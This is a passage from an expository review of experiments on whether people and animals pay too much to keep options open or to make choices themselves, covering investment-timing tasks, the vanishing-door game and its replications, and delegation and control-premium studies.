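A calculating agent could behave the same way, though, because a government that bans some newspapers may have something to hide or may ban more next year. To exclude these reasons, the experimenter can have the loss come from a stranger who knows nothing about b and will never meet the agent again. Even then, this test mainly detects reactance, because an agent could value choice itself without caring who threatens it. Freundt and colleagues make a similar comparison by having either another person or a coin toss decide for participants who don't choose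 for themselves.

### Other reasons for paying too much

An agent that is wrong about the odds can behave just like one with a drive for choice. If it thinks b has a five in six chance of being worth 8, it will pay up to 2.5, the same as the agent with the drive in the original example. The two differ when b is certain to be worth 4, because the mistaken agent then pays nothing. Munuera and colleagues also asked some participants to estimate how often each image gave a reward, to check for this kind of mistake.

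An agent can also misjudge the odds by picking the option that looks best. Suppose two images are each worth 5, but the agent's estimate of each is independently and equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher of the two estimates averages 5.5, while the estimate of a single forced image averages 5. An agent that took its estimates at face value would give up as much as 0.5 to choose between two images that are worth the same. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The problem is much smaller when one image always gives a reward and the other never does.

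Risk aversion can raise or lower what an agent will pay to keep an option. In the original example, an agent that pays 2 for b ends up with 6 or 3 instead of a certain 5, and a cautious agent may dislike that gamble. If its utility is the square root of what it receives, it will pay only about 1.4, so caution could hide a weak drive to keep choices open. Now suppose that a is worth 0 or 10, b is certainly worth 4, and the agent will learn nothing more before it chooses. Judged by expected value, b adds nothing, but the cautious agent would pay up to 1.5 for it because it prefers the safe item. For this reason, Freundt and colleagues estimate each participant's risk aversion before they set the lottery prizes.

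Some agents might keep b because they are curious what it will turn out to be worth. An experimenter can remove this motive by revealing b's value whether or not the agent keeps it. Munuera and colleagues point out that curiosity should fade once there is nothing left to discover, so a preference for choice that lasts through many familiar rounds needs another explanation.

Distrust is harder to remove. If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter won't hand over a, then having b as a backup is worth 0.4, even if the agent is certain that b is worth only 4. The experimenter could reduce this distrust by putting both items on the table at the start. Distrust of another person's judgment is less of a problem in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, because a participant who likes both lotteries equally has no reason to worry about which one a stranger picks.

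People may also come to like something more because they chose it. According to Munuera and colleagues, this seems to happen only when the alternatives are close in value. Experiments that use equally attractive lotteries could therefore produce this effect, whereas those that offer a choice between an image that always pays and one that never does should not. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, a preference for choice that appears in both is harder to attribute to a flaw in either one.

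Averages over a group can also mislead. In an example from Spiller and Ariely, 70% of people value coffee at $5 and tea at $1, and the rest value tea at $5 and coffee at $1. Everyone values a voucher for either drink at $4, a dollar less than their favorite drink. But the average values are only $3.80 for coffee and $2.20 for tea, so people seem to pay extra for the choice when the voucher is compared with these averages. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the excess payment separately for each person.

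### Where a drive might come from

Suppose an agent passes all these checks and still pays 1 for an item it will never use. Its motive doesn't depend on what it expects to gain, but it could have acquired that motive in several ways. Evolution may have favored ancestors who kept their options open without working out what each was worth. The agent may have learned the habit in a place where spare options were often useful. If it is a computer program, its developers may have rewarded it during training for keeping options. An ability to calculate could also have any of these origins. The agent would pay the same price in each case, so to learn where the motive came from, a researcher has to compare agents with different histories, such as programs trained with and without that reward.

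## Do people keep options open as much as the calculation recommends?

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the prizes and the odds, so they can calculate what an option is worth and compare that with what people do. These experiments have produced two results that seem to conflict. People who can invest now or later often invest too soon, although they wait longer when there is more reason to. But people who must act to keep an option tend to give up too much for it, even when it is worth nothing to them.

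### Learning to wait

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave 69 people 80 investment opportunities each. The project's value moved at random and the project could vanish at any moment, much as in the solo rounds of Anderson and colleagues' experiment. The best policy is again to invest the first time the value reaches a threshold, because the risk of vanishing has the same effect as an interest rate.

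The experiment had four settings, one low, two medium and one high, according to how far the threshold was above the cost. Anderson and colleagues used one of the medium settings and the high one, with thresholds of about 1.5 and 1.8 times the cost. In both, the value rose or fell by 3% five times a second. An opportunity lasted 29 seconds on average in the medium setting and 67 in the high one.

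In the low setting, people invested at close to the best value on average. In the other three they invested too early, though they waited for higher values when the threshold was higher. By the last 20 rounds they had come close to the best policy in these settings too. Oprea and colleagues also found that people responded too little to differences in volatility and in the risk that the opportunity would vanish, and that they differed from one another most in the high setting.

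These mistakes probably reduced profits only slightly. The formula behind the earlier table of thresholds implies that an investor in the high setting who always invested when the value reached 1.5 times the cost, instead of the best threshold of 1.8, would still earn about 94% of the best possible average profit. Investing at 1.3 times the cost would earn 78%. So people had good reason to stop investing when the value barely exceeded the cost, but little reason to find the exact threshold.

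People seem to have improved by adjusting after each mistake. After investing too early, they reliably waited longer. When they waited too long and missed the opportunity, their reactions varied much more but were stronger on average. Oprea and colleagues simulated this kind of learning and found that it settles near the best policy.

Other researchers have found people investing too early. *To Wait or Not to Wait?* (2020) reviews several such experiments, including one by Yavas and Sirmans in which 114 students invested earlier than they should have. In another, Miller and Shapira asked people to price options, and the prices were too low.

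The paper's own experiment offered people a project that cost 100 units and was worth 103 on average. They could invest at once, for an expected gain of 3 units, or try to buy the right to see the outcome first, which cost 20 units. After paying for that right, a buyer could expect to gain 8 units in one version of the experiment and 20 in another, so waiting was the better plan in both. The experimenters also varied how long people sat in the laboratory before they learned the outcome. People were more likely to recognise the benefit of waiting when the option was worth more, as they should, but also when the wait was 20 minutes instead of an hour. They may have taken the tedium of waiting into account, which the model leaves out.

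People sometimes respond to a relevant variable in the wrong direction. Collins's doctoral thesis, *Flexibility in investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined whether managers follow real options theory. It found that respondents tended to give lower values to investments with more time left before the option expired, although more time should make an option more valuable.

### Do investors ignore good news?

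Under the bad news principle, only the possible bad outcome should affect whether to invest now. In a stricter test, List and Haigh examined whether people follow this principle, collecting 279 decisions from students and 252 from professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade.

In their contract A1, a participant could pay 10 units and get 3 back immediately. A ball drawn from a bingo cage then determined whether the contract paid another 12 units or only 1, with even odds. Buying at once was worth 3 + 6.5 − 10, or −0.5 units on average. A participant who waited for the draw gave up the 3 units but could decline to buy if the payoff was 1. Waiting was therefore worth ½ × (12 − 10), or 1 unit on average.

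Under Contract A1, neither someone who follows the ordinary NPV rule nor someone who also considers the value of waiting would buy at once, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart. List and Haigh therefore raised the high payoff to 16 and then to 20. This gave buying at once an NPV of 1.5 or 3.5 units, but waiting was still 1.5 units better. They also raised the low payoff to 5 and to 7, which made it better to buy at once. The table shows how many students bought at once.

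| High payoff | Low payoff of 1 | Low payoff of 5 | Low payoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 | 21% | 52% | 91% |
| 20 | 19% | 69% | 89% |
| Average gain from buying at once instead of waiting | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The students reacted much more strongly to the low payoff than to the high one. List and Haigh's estimates imply that each extra unit on the low payoff roughly doubled the odds that a student would buy at once. An extra unit on the high payoff raised the odds by about a quarter, though that increase might be due to chance. Traders reacted less than students to the low payoff, and List and Haigh could not detect any reaction to the high one.

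The students' choices give little support to the idea that people generally act too soon. They bought at once 17% of the time when doing so cost them 1.5 units on average, and waited 12% of the time when waiting cost them the same amount. The traders were hastier and bought at once 42% and 31% of the time in the two contracts where the NPV was positive but waiting was better. The pattern is surprisingly clear given how small the stakes were. A unit was worth one cent to a student and four cents to a trader, so the typical mistake cost a student a cent and a half.

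Loss aversion could produce the same pattern. Someone who minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain will pay most attention to the low payoff, whether or not they understand the value of waiting. List and Haigh therefore recruited traders, because earlier research had found them less loss averse than other people. The traders' weaker reaction to the low payoff suggests that loss aversion explains part of the students' behaviour. But the traders also ignored the high payoff, as the theory recommends.

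As a second control, List and Haigh turned all the payoffs into losses. They gave each of 75 students $25 and a contract that was certain to lose $10. The students could swap the contract for a gamble at once or see a coin toss before deciding, but swapping after the toss cost $3 more. In one of the nine versions, swapping at once meant losing $16 or $1, and waiting meant losing $10 or $4.

Swapping at once had the better average only in the three versions where the worst loss was $12. Between 76% and 87% of students swapped at once in these versions, compared with 4% to 19% in the other six. Of the 75 students, 42 made the choice with the best average every time. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, because the standard theory implies that people facing only losses will take extra risks to avoid them. About 10% of the students took such a risk at least once. The control works only if the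 students already thought of the $25 as their own, which List and Haigh admit is an open question.

### When people wait too long

In some tasks people wait too long, or learn too much before they act. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people choose between uncertain options either immediately or after gathering more information. People gathered too much when information was expensive and too little when it was cheap. They lost 10% to 25% of what they could have earned, but tended to improve with time. They may have had a rough idea of how much information is enough and adjusted it too little when the price changed.

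People can also wait too long because they regret a chance they have already missed. Strack and Viefers (2021), in *Too Proud to Stop*, found that many participants in a laboratory experiment were reluctant to stop at a value below the highest they had seen, like an investor who won't sell a share until it returns to its old peak. Dertwinkel-Kalt (2023), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, gives a different explanation for holding on. People may keep gambling on something that loses money on average because they pay too much attention to the outcomes that would change their wealth the most, such as a large gain.

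People can put off a decision simply because it is important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and had no material benefit. The exception was when one alternative was clearly better than the others.

### The door game

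In all these tasks, people who do nothing keep the option of acting later. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) studies options that disappear unless people make an effort to keep them. One example is a student who can't decide between computer programming and poetry, and has to keep taking classes in both.

They built a computer game with three doors, and each player had 100 clicks. Clicking on a door used one click and took the player into the room behind it but paid nothing. Each click inside a room paid a random amount of money. All three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, although the players didn't know this.

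For some of the 157 players, the doors were permanent. For the others, every click shrank the doors to the two rooms they weren't in, and a door disappeared for good if they ignored it for 15 clicks. Clicking a shrinking door restored its full size but also moved the player to that room, which cost them a payment.

Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when doors were permanent and 16.70 times when doors could vanish. Someone who picked a room and stayed there would have earned the most. Compared with that, players with permanent doors earned 8% less and those with vanishing doors earned 14% less.

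This doesn't yet prove that the players switched too often, because quasi-option value could have justified the extra switches. A player who doesn't know what the rooms pay can learn more by visiting them, and if the doors might close forever, keeping them open in the meantime can be worth a few clicks.

Shin and Ariely therefore ran a second experiment in which some players knew more about the payoffs. One group played a full practice game first. Another learned that all three rooms paid the same on average and saw a graph of how the payments varied, but didn't know which room was which. A player in this second group who cared only about average earnings had nothing to gain from switching.

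Better-informed players switched less overall. But vanishing doors still made people switch more, and this increase was not detectably smaller in the better-informed groups. The experiment divided 105 people into six groups of about 17 or 18, so a moderate effect of information could have gone undetected.

The players' other choices are harder to explain as learning. Some went to another room, clicked there once and came back, which uses two unpaid clicks to get one new observation. This was rare, but players with vanishing doors did it about five times as often as players with permanent doors. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least favorite room after about 10 clicks, and players with vanishing doors after about 27 of their 50 clicks. This difference grew with practice.

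The players may also have overlooked the cost of switching because it was only a payment they didn't receive. In a third experiment, with 86 people, Shin and Ariely charged some players an extra 3 cents per switch and showed the loss on the screen. These players switched somewhat less, but across both groups, players still averaged 13.26 switches with vanishing doors and 5.36 with permanent ones.

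### When a lost door costs nothing to reopen

The fourth experiment comes closest to measuring an excess payment. When a door disappeared, Shin and Ariely let some players bring it back by clicking on a box that appeared in its place, which also took them into the room. Depending on the group, this cost nothing extra, 6 cents or 30 cents.

When a closed door can be reopened for free, the calculated value of keeping it open is zero, so a player who followed the calculation would switch doors as often as in the game where doors never close.

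| Version of the game | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent doors | 6.06 |
| Vanishing doors, free to reopen | 10.38 |
| Vanishing doors, 6 cents to reopen | 13.00 |
| Vanishing doors, 30 cents to reopen | 12.12 |
| Vanishing doors, impossible to reopen | 12.76 |

Players who could reopen doors for free made 4.32 more switches on average than players whose doors never closed. The rooms paid an average of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents a click, so the extra switches cost about 13 to 15 cents, or about 4% of the best possible average earnings of about $3.50 a game.

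A calculating player should try harder to keep a door open when reopening it costs 30 cents than when it is free. But Shin and Ariely detected no difference in effort between the three reopening prices, although the groups were again small, with 91 people spread over the five versions.

Shin and Ariely conclude that the players were trying to avoid the pain of a loss rather than seeking flexibility. The design supports this, because a player who wanted every room available at every moment would also have had no reason to click. But players might not have trusted the button, or might not have realized that it made the shrinking harmless. Distraction is a less likely explanation, because in a separate experiment they changed how visible the disappearance was and saw no effect on what people did.

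Shin and Ariely's other evidence for an attachment to doors is weaker. Players were four times more likely to abandon a less familiar room first, which Shin and Ariely interpret as attachment to the more familiar rooms. But players also click more in a room that has paid them well so far, so the less familiar room may be the one that has paid less, and it makes sense to give that room up.

### What other experimenters found

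The basic finding has held up. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) tried the game with nine doors and 300 clicks in *When to Walk Away*. Having so many doors didn't make it easier for people to let some go, although the researchers had expected it to. When all nine rooms paid the same on average and doors could vanish, people still switched about four times in their last ten clicks, when keeping a door open was worth almost nothing.

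People did much better when the rooms differed in value. When rooms gave 5, 3 or 1 points a click, people with vanishing doors kept one to three of them open, compared with four to six when all the rooms gave the same. It may be hard to give up an option when nothing marks it as the worst. The difference in value probably has to be large to help, because players in Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment still switched too often even though its rooms were also unequal. Ejova and colleagues had only 32 participants, eight in each version of the game, whose strategies varied widely, so the exact numbers mean little.

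In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) asked whether people keep more options open when they expect to need them. In their experiment, 63 students at the University of Göttingen visited three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and one slot machine per room. According to rumour, the machines in one casino paid less the longer someone played them, those in another paid more, and those in the third didn't change. In fact, none of the machines changed with use.

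In the casino with supposedly stable machines, students switched 5.5 times when rooms were permanent and 8.9 times when rooms could close. The gap was particularly large in the casino where machines supposedly wore out. This fits the calculation, because a player whose machine is getting worse will soon want another one. But there was also a gap in the casino where machines supposedly improved, even though a player there has the most to gain by staying put.

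The threat of closure didn't make the students noticeably worse at finding the better rooms. They lost points mainly because they switched so often, losing an average of 55 points each time.

*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) is the largest replication, with 400 people in one experiment and 300 in another. Each game had six options and 50 clicks, and every click on an option earned points. Switching carried no penalty, so the only loss from keeping a poor option came from clicking on it instead of a better one. In the vanishing version, a counter beside each option showed how many clicks it had left, starting from 15.

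The options' values were constant for some participants and drifted slowly or quickly for others. In the first experiment the values had an upper limit, so good options often became bad and vice versa. The second experiment removed the limit, and one option often became much better than the rest and stayed that way. The table shows the average number of options people kept over the whole game when options could vanish. It also shows how often people's last five clicks were on one of the two best options, with vanished options still counted in the ranking.

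| Experiment and rate of change | Options kept, out of six | Good choices, permanent options | Good choices, vanishing options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no change | 4.6 | 96% | 82% |
| First, slow | 4.9 | 68% | 54% |
| First, fast | 5.2 | 50% | 41% |
| Second, no change | 4.7 | 93% | 82% |
| Second, slow | 4.8 | 75% | 60% |
| Second, fast | 4.6 | 70% | 53% |

People kept slightly more options open when faster change made them more likely to need those options, and kept no more open when one option was likely to end up far ahead of the others. But they made fewer good choices in every version of the game where options could vanish.

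Some of this drop was unavoidable, because nobody can choose a good option after it has disappeared. To separate this effect from a change in strategy, Navarro and colleagues compared people with a computer model that learns each option's value from experience and chooses an option more often the likelier it seems to be the best. The model predicted people's choices very well when options were permanent. When options could vanish, the model usually had one or two left at the end of a game, while people had three or four and chose good options less often than it did. The model doesn't account for options vanishing, so its strategy isn't the best possible, but people did worse than the model because they kept more options open.

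Two independent research groups have therefore reproduced Shin and Ariely's main result, that the threat of losing an option makes people work harder to keep it. The 2009 and 2018 papers count as one group's work because Navarro worked on both. Whether people will give up money to keep options open is less certain. Navarro and colleagues paid everyone $1.70 regardless of score, and the Göttingen students received course credit or an hourly wage, so only Ejova and colleagues' 32 participants earned more by playing well. None of the three replications let people reopen options for free, so the best evidence of an excess payment still comes from one experiment with about 20 people in each of the two key groups.

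### Could one explanation cover both patterns?

People may adjust too little to their circumstances. Oprea and colleagues found that investors responded too weakly to volatility, and Descamps and colleagues found that people responded too weakly to the price of information. Someone who adjusts too little waits too briefly when a long wait is best and too long when a short one is best. In a door game where the best policy is to preserve no options, any mistake about how many to preserve means preserving too many.

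This would explain why the two kinds of experiment seem to conflict, but it can't be the whole explanation. People switched more when doors could disappear, even when reopening them was free and the best policy was therefore the same as with permanent doors. A taste for being busy could make people invest too early and click too much, but it doesn't explain this difference either, because players with permanent doors had just as many opportunities to click.

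A dislike of losing opportunities fits more of the evidence. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the project could vanish at any moment, and people could be sure of getting something from it only by investing. In the door game, players saved a door by clicking on it. The same motive could make people use one option too early and hold on to another for too long. As this explanation would predict, investors also reacted more strongly on average to missing a project than to investing too early. In List and Haigh's experiment, the contracts were still on offer after the draw, and students were hardly more likely to hurry than to delay when the two mistakes cost the same.

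These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would use two versions of Oprea and colleagues' task. In one, the project would have a 0.3% chance of vanishing at each step. In the other, it would never vanish, but the profit from investing would shrink by 0.3% at each step. The average profit from any threshold is the same in both, so a risk-neutral investor should use the same threshold. If people invested earlier when the project could vanish, a likely reason would be that they dislike losing it, though the experimenter would also have to measure their risk aversion.

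People may also respond to the presence of a threat more than to its size. Navarro and colleagues found that people became steadily more likely to choose an option as its counter ran down, even when it still had more than ten clicks left. With six options, a player can visit all the others twice before an option with 11 clicks left is in danger. People seem to have treated the countdown as if the option might disappear at any moment. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may have been generalising from situations where being closer to a danger does make harm more likely.

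The threat of losing an option doesn't always lead people to overpay. In *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, Marcu and Noussair (2022) let people searching through a series of offers pay to hold one open while they kept looking. People responded to changes in the cost of freezing an offer and the length of the search broadly as the model of optimal search predicts. Adding regret or risk aversion to the model did not improve its predictions. These participants had to decide whether a particular offer was worth a stated fee, which may be easier than judging what a shrinking door is worth. But people in Shin and Ariely's third experiment overpaid even when the fee was stated, so stating the fee can't by itself explain the difference.

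People may also dislike not knowing the odds. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, analyse a decision maker who prepares for the worst of several plausible sets of probabilities. Compared with someone who has a single set, this person tends to gather too much information when uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when it is high, so one motive could produce both mistakes. But this result is theoretical, and it doesn't apply easily to List and Haigh's traders, who knew that the odds were even and still often bought too soon.

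Navarro and colleagues list several other explanations that their data can't distinguish. People may overestimate how quickly values change, or act as if the game will last longer than it does. Either belief would make it sensible to keep more options. People may also know that they are bad at planning ahead and keep spare options as insurance against their own mistakes. Under each explanation, the extra clicks would result from a calculation based on poor estimates, but none explains why people clicked more when they could reopen a lost door for free.

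Practice may also matter. The investors in Oprea and colleagues' experiment needed about 60 rounds to get close to the best policy. Navarro and colleagues' participants played only three games, but by the third they let more options go and usually scored higher. Shin and Ariely's players had at most 100 practice clicks. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people would eventually let the options go.

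## Do people and animals pay for choice when it brings no benefit?

Players in the door game may have kept doors open because they didn't trust the button that would reopen them. Delegation experiments leave less room for such doubts. A participant chooses whether to make a decision herself or let someone else make it. No new information arrives between that choice and the decision, so control has no option value. It is worth only the difference between what her own decision would earn on average and what the other party's would. If she gives up more than that to decide for herself, economists call the excess a control premium.

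### Choosing between meaningless shapes

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked people to pick the better of two coloured shapes. A correct pick earned £10 in half of the rounds and avoided a £10 loss in the other half. They told participants to look for rules, if there were any. There were none, and every pick had a 50% chance of being correct.

After 120 practice rounds, participants could let a computer program choose for them. Each round offered a different program, and participants saw its success rate and its fee, which they paid only if it picked correctly. For example, a program that is right 90% of the time and charges £2 earns a participant £7.20 on average (0.9 × £8), compared with £5 for choosing alone. No shape appeared twice and participants didn't see the results, so they couldn't learn anything by choosing for themselves.

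The 50 people in the analysis delegated in about 29% of the rounds, while someone who cared only about money would have delegated in half. When they could win money, they kept control in 47% of the rounds where delegating paid better, but delegated in only 5% of the rounds where it paid worse. Careless mistakes would have been about equally common in both directions.

Overconfidence only partly explains these lopsided mistakes. Participants thought, on average, that they were right 57% of the time, so the researchers recalculated the best decision in each round using each person's estimate of their own accuracy. By this standard, people still kept control in 44% of the winning rounds where they should have delegated, and delegated in 9% of those where they shouldn't have. The average participant was equally likely to delegate or not when a program was worth £8.15, which implies a control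 premium of £3.15, or £2.50 after allowing for overconfidence.

A single estimate per person could miss differences in confidence between pairs. Participants saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so they may have felt surer about some pairs than others and had good reason to keep those for themselves. But someone who reasons like this should also readily delegate the other pairs, even to a mediocre program, and people hardly ever did that.

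People delegated just as rarely in rounds where they could only lose money as in the other rounds, even though delegating might have spared them regret over a bad choice. After allowing for overconfidence, the premium they paid to choose for themselves was £3.53.

Participants may have known that keeping control was costing them money. When asked how often they had made the right decision about delegating, they answered accurately on average. There is weaker evidence that individuals could judge their own decisions. People who delegated well tended to rate themselves higher, but the correlation was only 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains.

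### Do people also pay to avoid relying on a person?

These participants might just have disliked relying on a computer. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) used human partners instead. Students looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they, or a partner they had never met, would answer correctly. They learned only afterwards that they could choose between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed the two probabilities they had estimated.

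In the published version, Owens and colleagues (2014) report that students bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, although their own estimates favored doing so in only 56.4%. As a result, they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. Students varied a lot in this preference. In the 2012 version, the most common premium for betting on themselves was zero, just over a quarter of students had a positive premium, and some preferred to bet on their partner.

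Students may have avoided betting on their partner because they felt less sure of their estimate of the partner's chances. To check this, Owens and colleagues told some students how the partner had scored on an earlier quiz, how confident the partner was, and how many previous participants had got the question right. They found little evidence that this information reduced the premium. The method may understate the premium, because the students' estimates helped determine whether they would be paid for their own answer or by a random draw. A student who liked control therefore had a reason to exaggerate her chances of answering correctly.

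Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the premium without asking about beliefs. In their game, a principal can make a decision or pass it to an agent. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and pays for a level of effort, which sets the project's chance of success. The principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would pass on the decision. At that level she is indifferent between keeping the decision and passing it on, and each alternative amounts to a gamble with known odds.

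Later, the principals saw the same gambles again, with no mention of who had made the decision, and stated how large a guaranteed payment each was worth to them. Suppose a principal values the gamble from keeping control at 100 points and the one from giving it up at 117. She was indifferent between them in the game, so control itself must have been worth 17 points to her.

On average, the gambles from giving up control were worth 16.7% more than those from keeping it. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on control. The average was positive in all ten versions of the game, and doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value of control. The average may be too high because in 16% of cases the principal named the lowest effort the game allowed, and some of them might have accepted even less, although a separate check suggested that this almost never happened. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter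 (2023) repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and got very similar results. They also found that teams valued control as much as individuals did.

In two online experiments, Freundt and colleagues asked 1,422 people how much they would pay to choose between two lotteries they liked equally, rather than let a stranger choose. They found that 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose. On average, people would pay 5% of what the lotteries were worth.

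The researchers also checked whether participants liked the lotteries equally. About half had made choices consistent enough to estimate their tastes precisely. This group would pay 5.6% to choose, although choosing could have improved their lottery by less than 1%. Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* found that many people in all nine countries surveyed were willing to pay for choice, but countries differed greatly.

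### Free and forced choice

Researchers can test whether animals value choice by letting them pick between a "free" option, which leads to a further choice, and a "forced" option, which doesn't. Munuera and colleagues cite experiments in which rats, pigeons and monkeys preferred the free option. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) note in *Born to Choose* that animals do this even when the expected reward is the same and the second choice takes extra energy.

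These results are harder to interpret than the human ones because experimenters can't tell a pigeon that both keys will keep working. A bird that values the second key in case the first one fails is behaving sensibly. Long training should weaken the expectation that a key might fail, but may not remove it.

With people, researchers can check what participants have learned. In the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, 58 people who already knew how often each image gave a reward chose the free-choice option 64% of the time. The table compares what several explanations predict with what people did in this experiment and two others.

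| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or exploration | The preference fades as the images become familiar | It was there from the start and did not fade |
| Boredom | People try different images, or prefer the option with more variety | Most kept picking the best image, and they preferred the free option even when the forced one gave more variety |
| Liking an image more after choosing it | No preference when one free image always pays and the other never does | They still chose the free option 66% of the time |
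| Misjudging the rewards | People overestimate the free images | Their estimates were about equally accurate for free and forced images |

To measure the preference, the researchers raised the chance of a reward from the forced option while the best free image still gave a reward 75% of the time. When the forced option's chance was also 75%, people chose the free option 68% of the time. This fell to 49% when the forced option's chance was 85%, and to 39% when it was 95%. On average, people would have been indifferent between the two options when the forced option's chance was about 88%.

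That is a lot to give up for choice, but it isn't clear that people were giving up money. They received a fixed €30 and were told they would get another €10 if they did everything correctly. The rewards in the game were pictures of a euro sign, and participants might have cared more about choosing freely than about collecting pictures. The delegation experiments are better evidence on this point because they paid people according to their results.

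Attitudes to risk explain some of the differences between people. For 28% of participants in the first experiment, the model that best fitted their choices gave extra weight to the worst possible outcome. These people liked choosing when all the images were equally good, but less so when one was much worse, even though they rarely or never picked the bad one. Most of them seem to have both enjoyed choosing and feared making a mistake.

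In the last experiment, the computer sometimes replaced the image a person had picked with the other one. If people wanted to choose because it gave them control, their preference for choosing should have weakened as swaps became more frequent. When the computer swapped 30% of the images, that preference fell by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, people who had just taken the forced option became less likely to switch back to the free one.

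People were normally more likely to repeat a choice that had earned a reward, but after a swap they tended to repeat their original choice whether or not they had won. Munuera and colleagues suggest that they were trying to regain control. But all the images in this experiment produced rewards equally often, so repeating a choice didn't reduce the chance of winning. People may also have ignored results that their own choice hadn't produced, rather than trying to regain control.

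### Does it matter who takes the choice away?

A person driven by reactance should resist losing a choice to someone else more than losing it to chance. Freundt and colleagues came close to testing this by replacing the stranger with a coin toss for some participants. The average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, but 46.7% would still pay something.

About half of the premium therefore seems to depend on another person being involved. This isn't quite reactance, because the stranger hadn't threatened anyone's freedom and took over only if the participant agreed. The researchers point out that the other half may partly reflect some people's dislike of leaving things to chance rather than a liking for choice, and their data can't separate the two motives.

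Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how much other people matter. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) adapted Bartling and colleagues' game to separate three motives: independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal could neither control another person nor depend on one. In both France and Japan, only self-reliance made a significant difference. But in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, which used a different experiment, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people valued control mainly because they disliked interference from others. Freundt and colleagues' results suggest that self-reliance and dislike of interference both play a role, and an experiment's design may determine which is easier to detect.

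Losing control can be upsetting even when nobody is to blame. Leotti and colleagues describe research in which four-month-old babies learned that their actions produced a reward. When the researchers broke this connection, the babies became upset even if the rewards kept coming. Adults who had learned to control something unpleasant became more afraid of it when they lost that control, and tried harder to regain control.

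None of these experiments compares losing an option by accident with having someone deliberately remove it, so for now the evidence that people dislike depending on others is stronger than the evidence that they will pay extra to defy a threat.

### People who would rather not choose

More than a quarter of the participants in Freundt and colleagues' study would pay to avoid choosing, giving up an average of 9% of the lottery's value. The researchers also cite three earlier studies in which some people paid to let a random device choose for them. A theory of why people like choice has to allow for people who prefer to avoid it.

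People may want options without wanting the work of choosing between them. Leotti and colleagues cite a healthcare survey in which 95.6% of 823 people said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same about making them. For example, a patient who keeps the right to overrule her doctor but never uses it has a choice without having to make one. Most delegation experiments can't detect this preference, because participants who keep control also have to make the decision.

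Too many alternatives can also put people off. In a well-known study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers were more likely to buy jam when they saw six kinds than when they saw 24. This effect, known as choice overload, is inconsistent. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, although it varied a lot between experiments.

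Choosing also brings responsibility. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) allows the preference for delegating to be positive or negative. A person who delegates loses control but also escapes blame for the result. The paper proposes that people compare their confidence in their own decision with their confidence in the delegate's, and that this preference then shifts their choice toward or away from delegating.

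In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with help from AI. The most popular kind of assistant, preferred by 44%, gave advice and left the decision to them, though an AI that negotiated on their behalf might have done better. Participants didn't know how well each assistant would perform, so their preference isn't a clean measure of a control premium, which is what people will give up to make a decision themselves.

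*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports on games with real consequences in which people could let an AI decide for them. Players delegated at least 20% of decisions in every situation, and more than half of decisions about whether to trust another player. But those who delegated didn't have to justify their decision in writing, so some may have delegated just to save effort.

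None of this rules out a liking for choice. The amount a person will pay to choose depends on how far her liking for choice outweighs the effort, worry and blame that come with it. A positive premium shows that the liking is stronger, but someone who pays to delegate might have a weak liking for choice or a strong fear of regret.

### Why might evolution have produced a liking for choice?

Leotti and colleagues argue that people are born with a need for control because it helped their ancestors survive. An animal can get food and avoid danger only by acting, and it has little reason to act if it doesn't expect its actions to work. They point out that a desire for control appears in animals and in very young babies, before anyone could have taught them to value independence. They also cite brain imaging studies in which the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active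 when people had chosen a reward than when they got the same reward without a choice.

This evidence suggests that the desire for choice appears early and is widespread. The advantage it gave is less clear. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people's own choices usually suit them better than choices others make for them, so valuing choice is a rule of thumb that works most of the time. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice became rewarding because it was useful in the environments where the brain evolved. On this view, a liking for choice saves the effort of calculating what each option is worth.

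An invented example shows how such a rule could be better than calculation. An animal can visit a single fruit tree or walk further to a pair of trees, but it can eat from only one tree a day. A tree with fruit provides 10 units of energy, and the longer walk uses 1 extra unit. In nine places out of ten, each tree has fruit half the time, so the single tree provides 5 units on average and the pair provides 7.5. After the longer walk, the pair is still better by 1.5. In the tenth place, every tree always has fruit, so walking to the pair wastes 1 unit.

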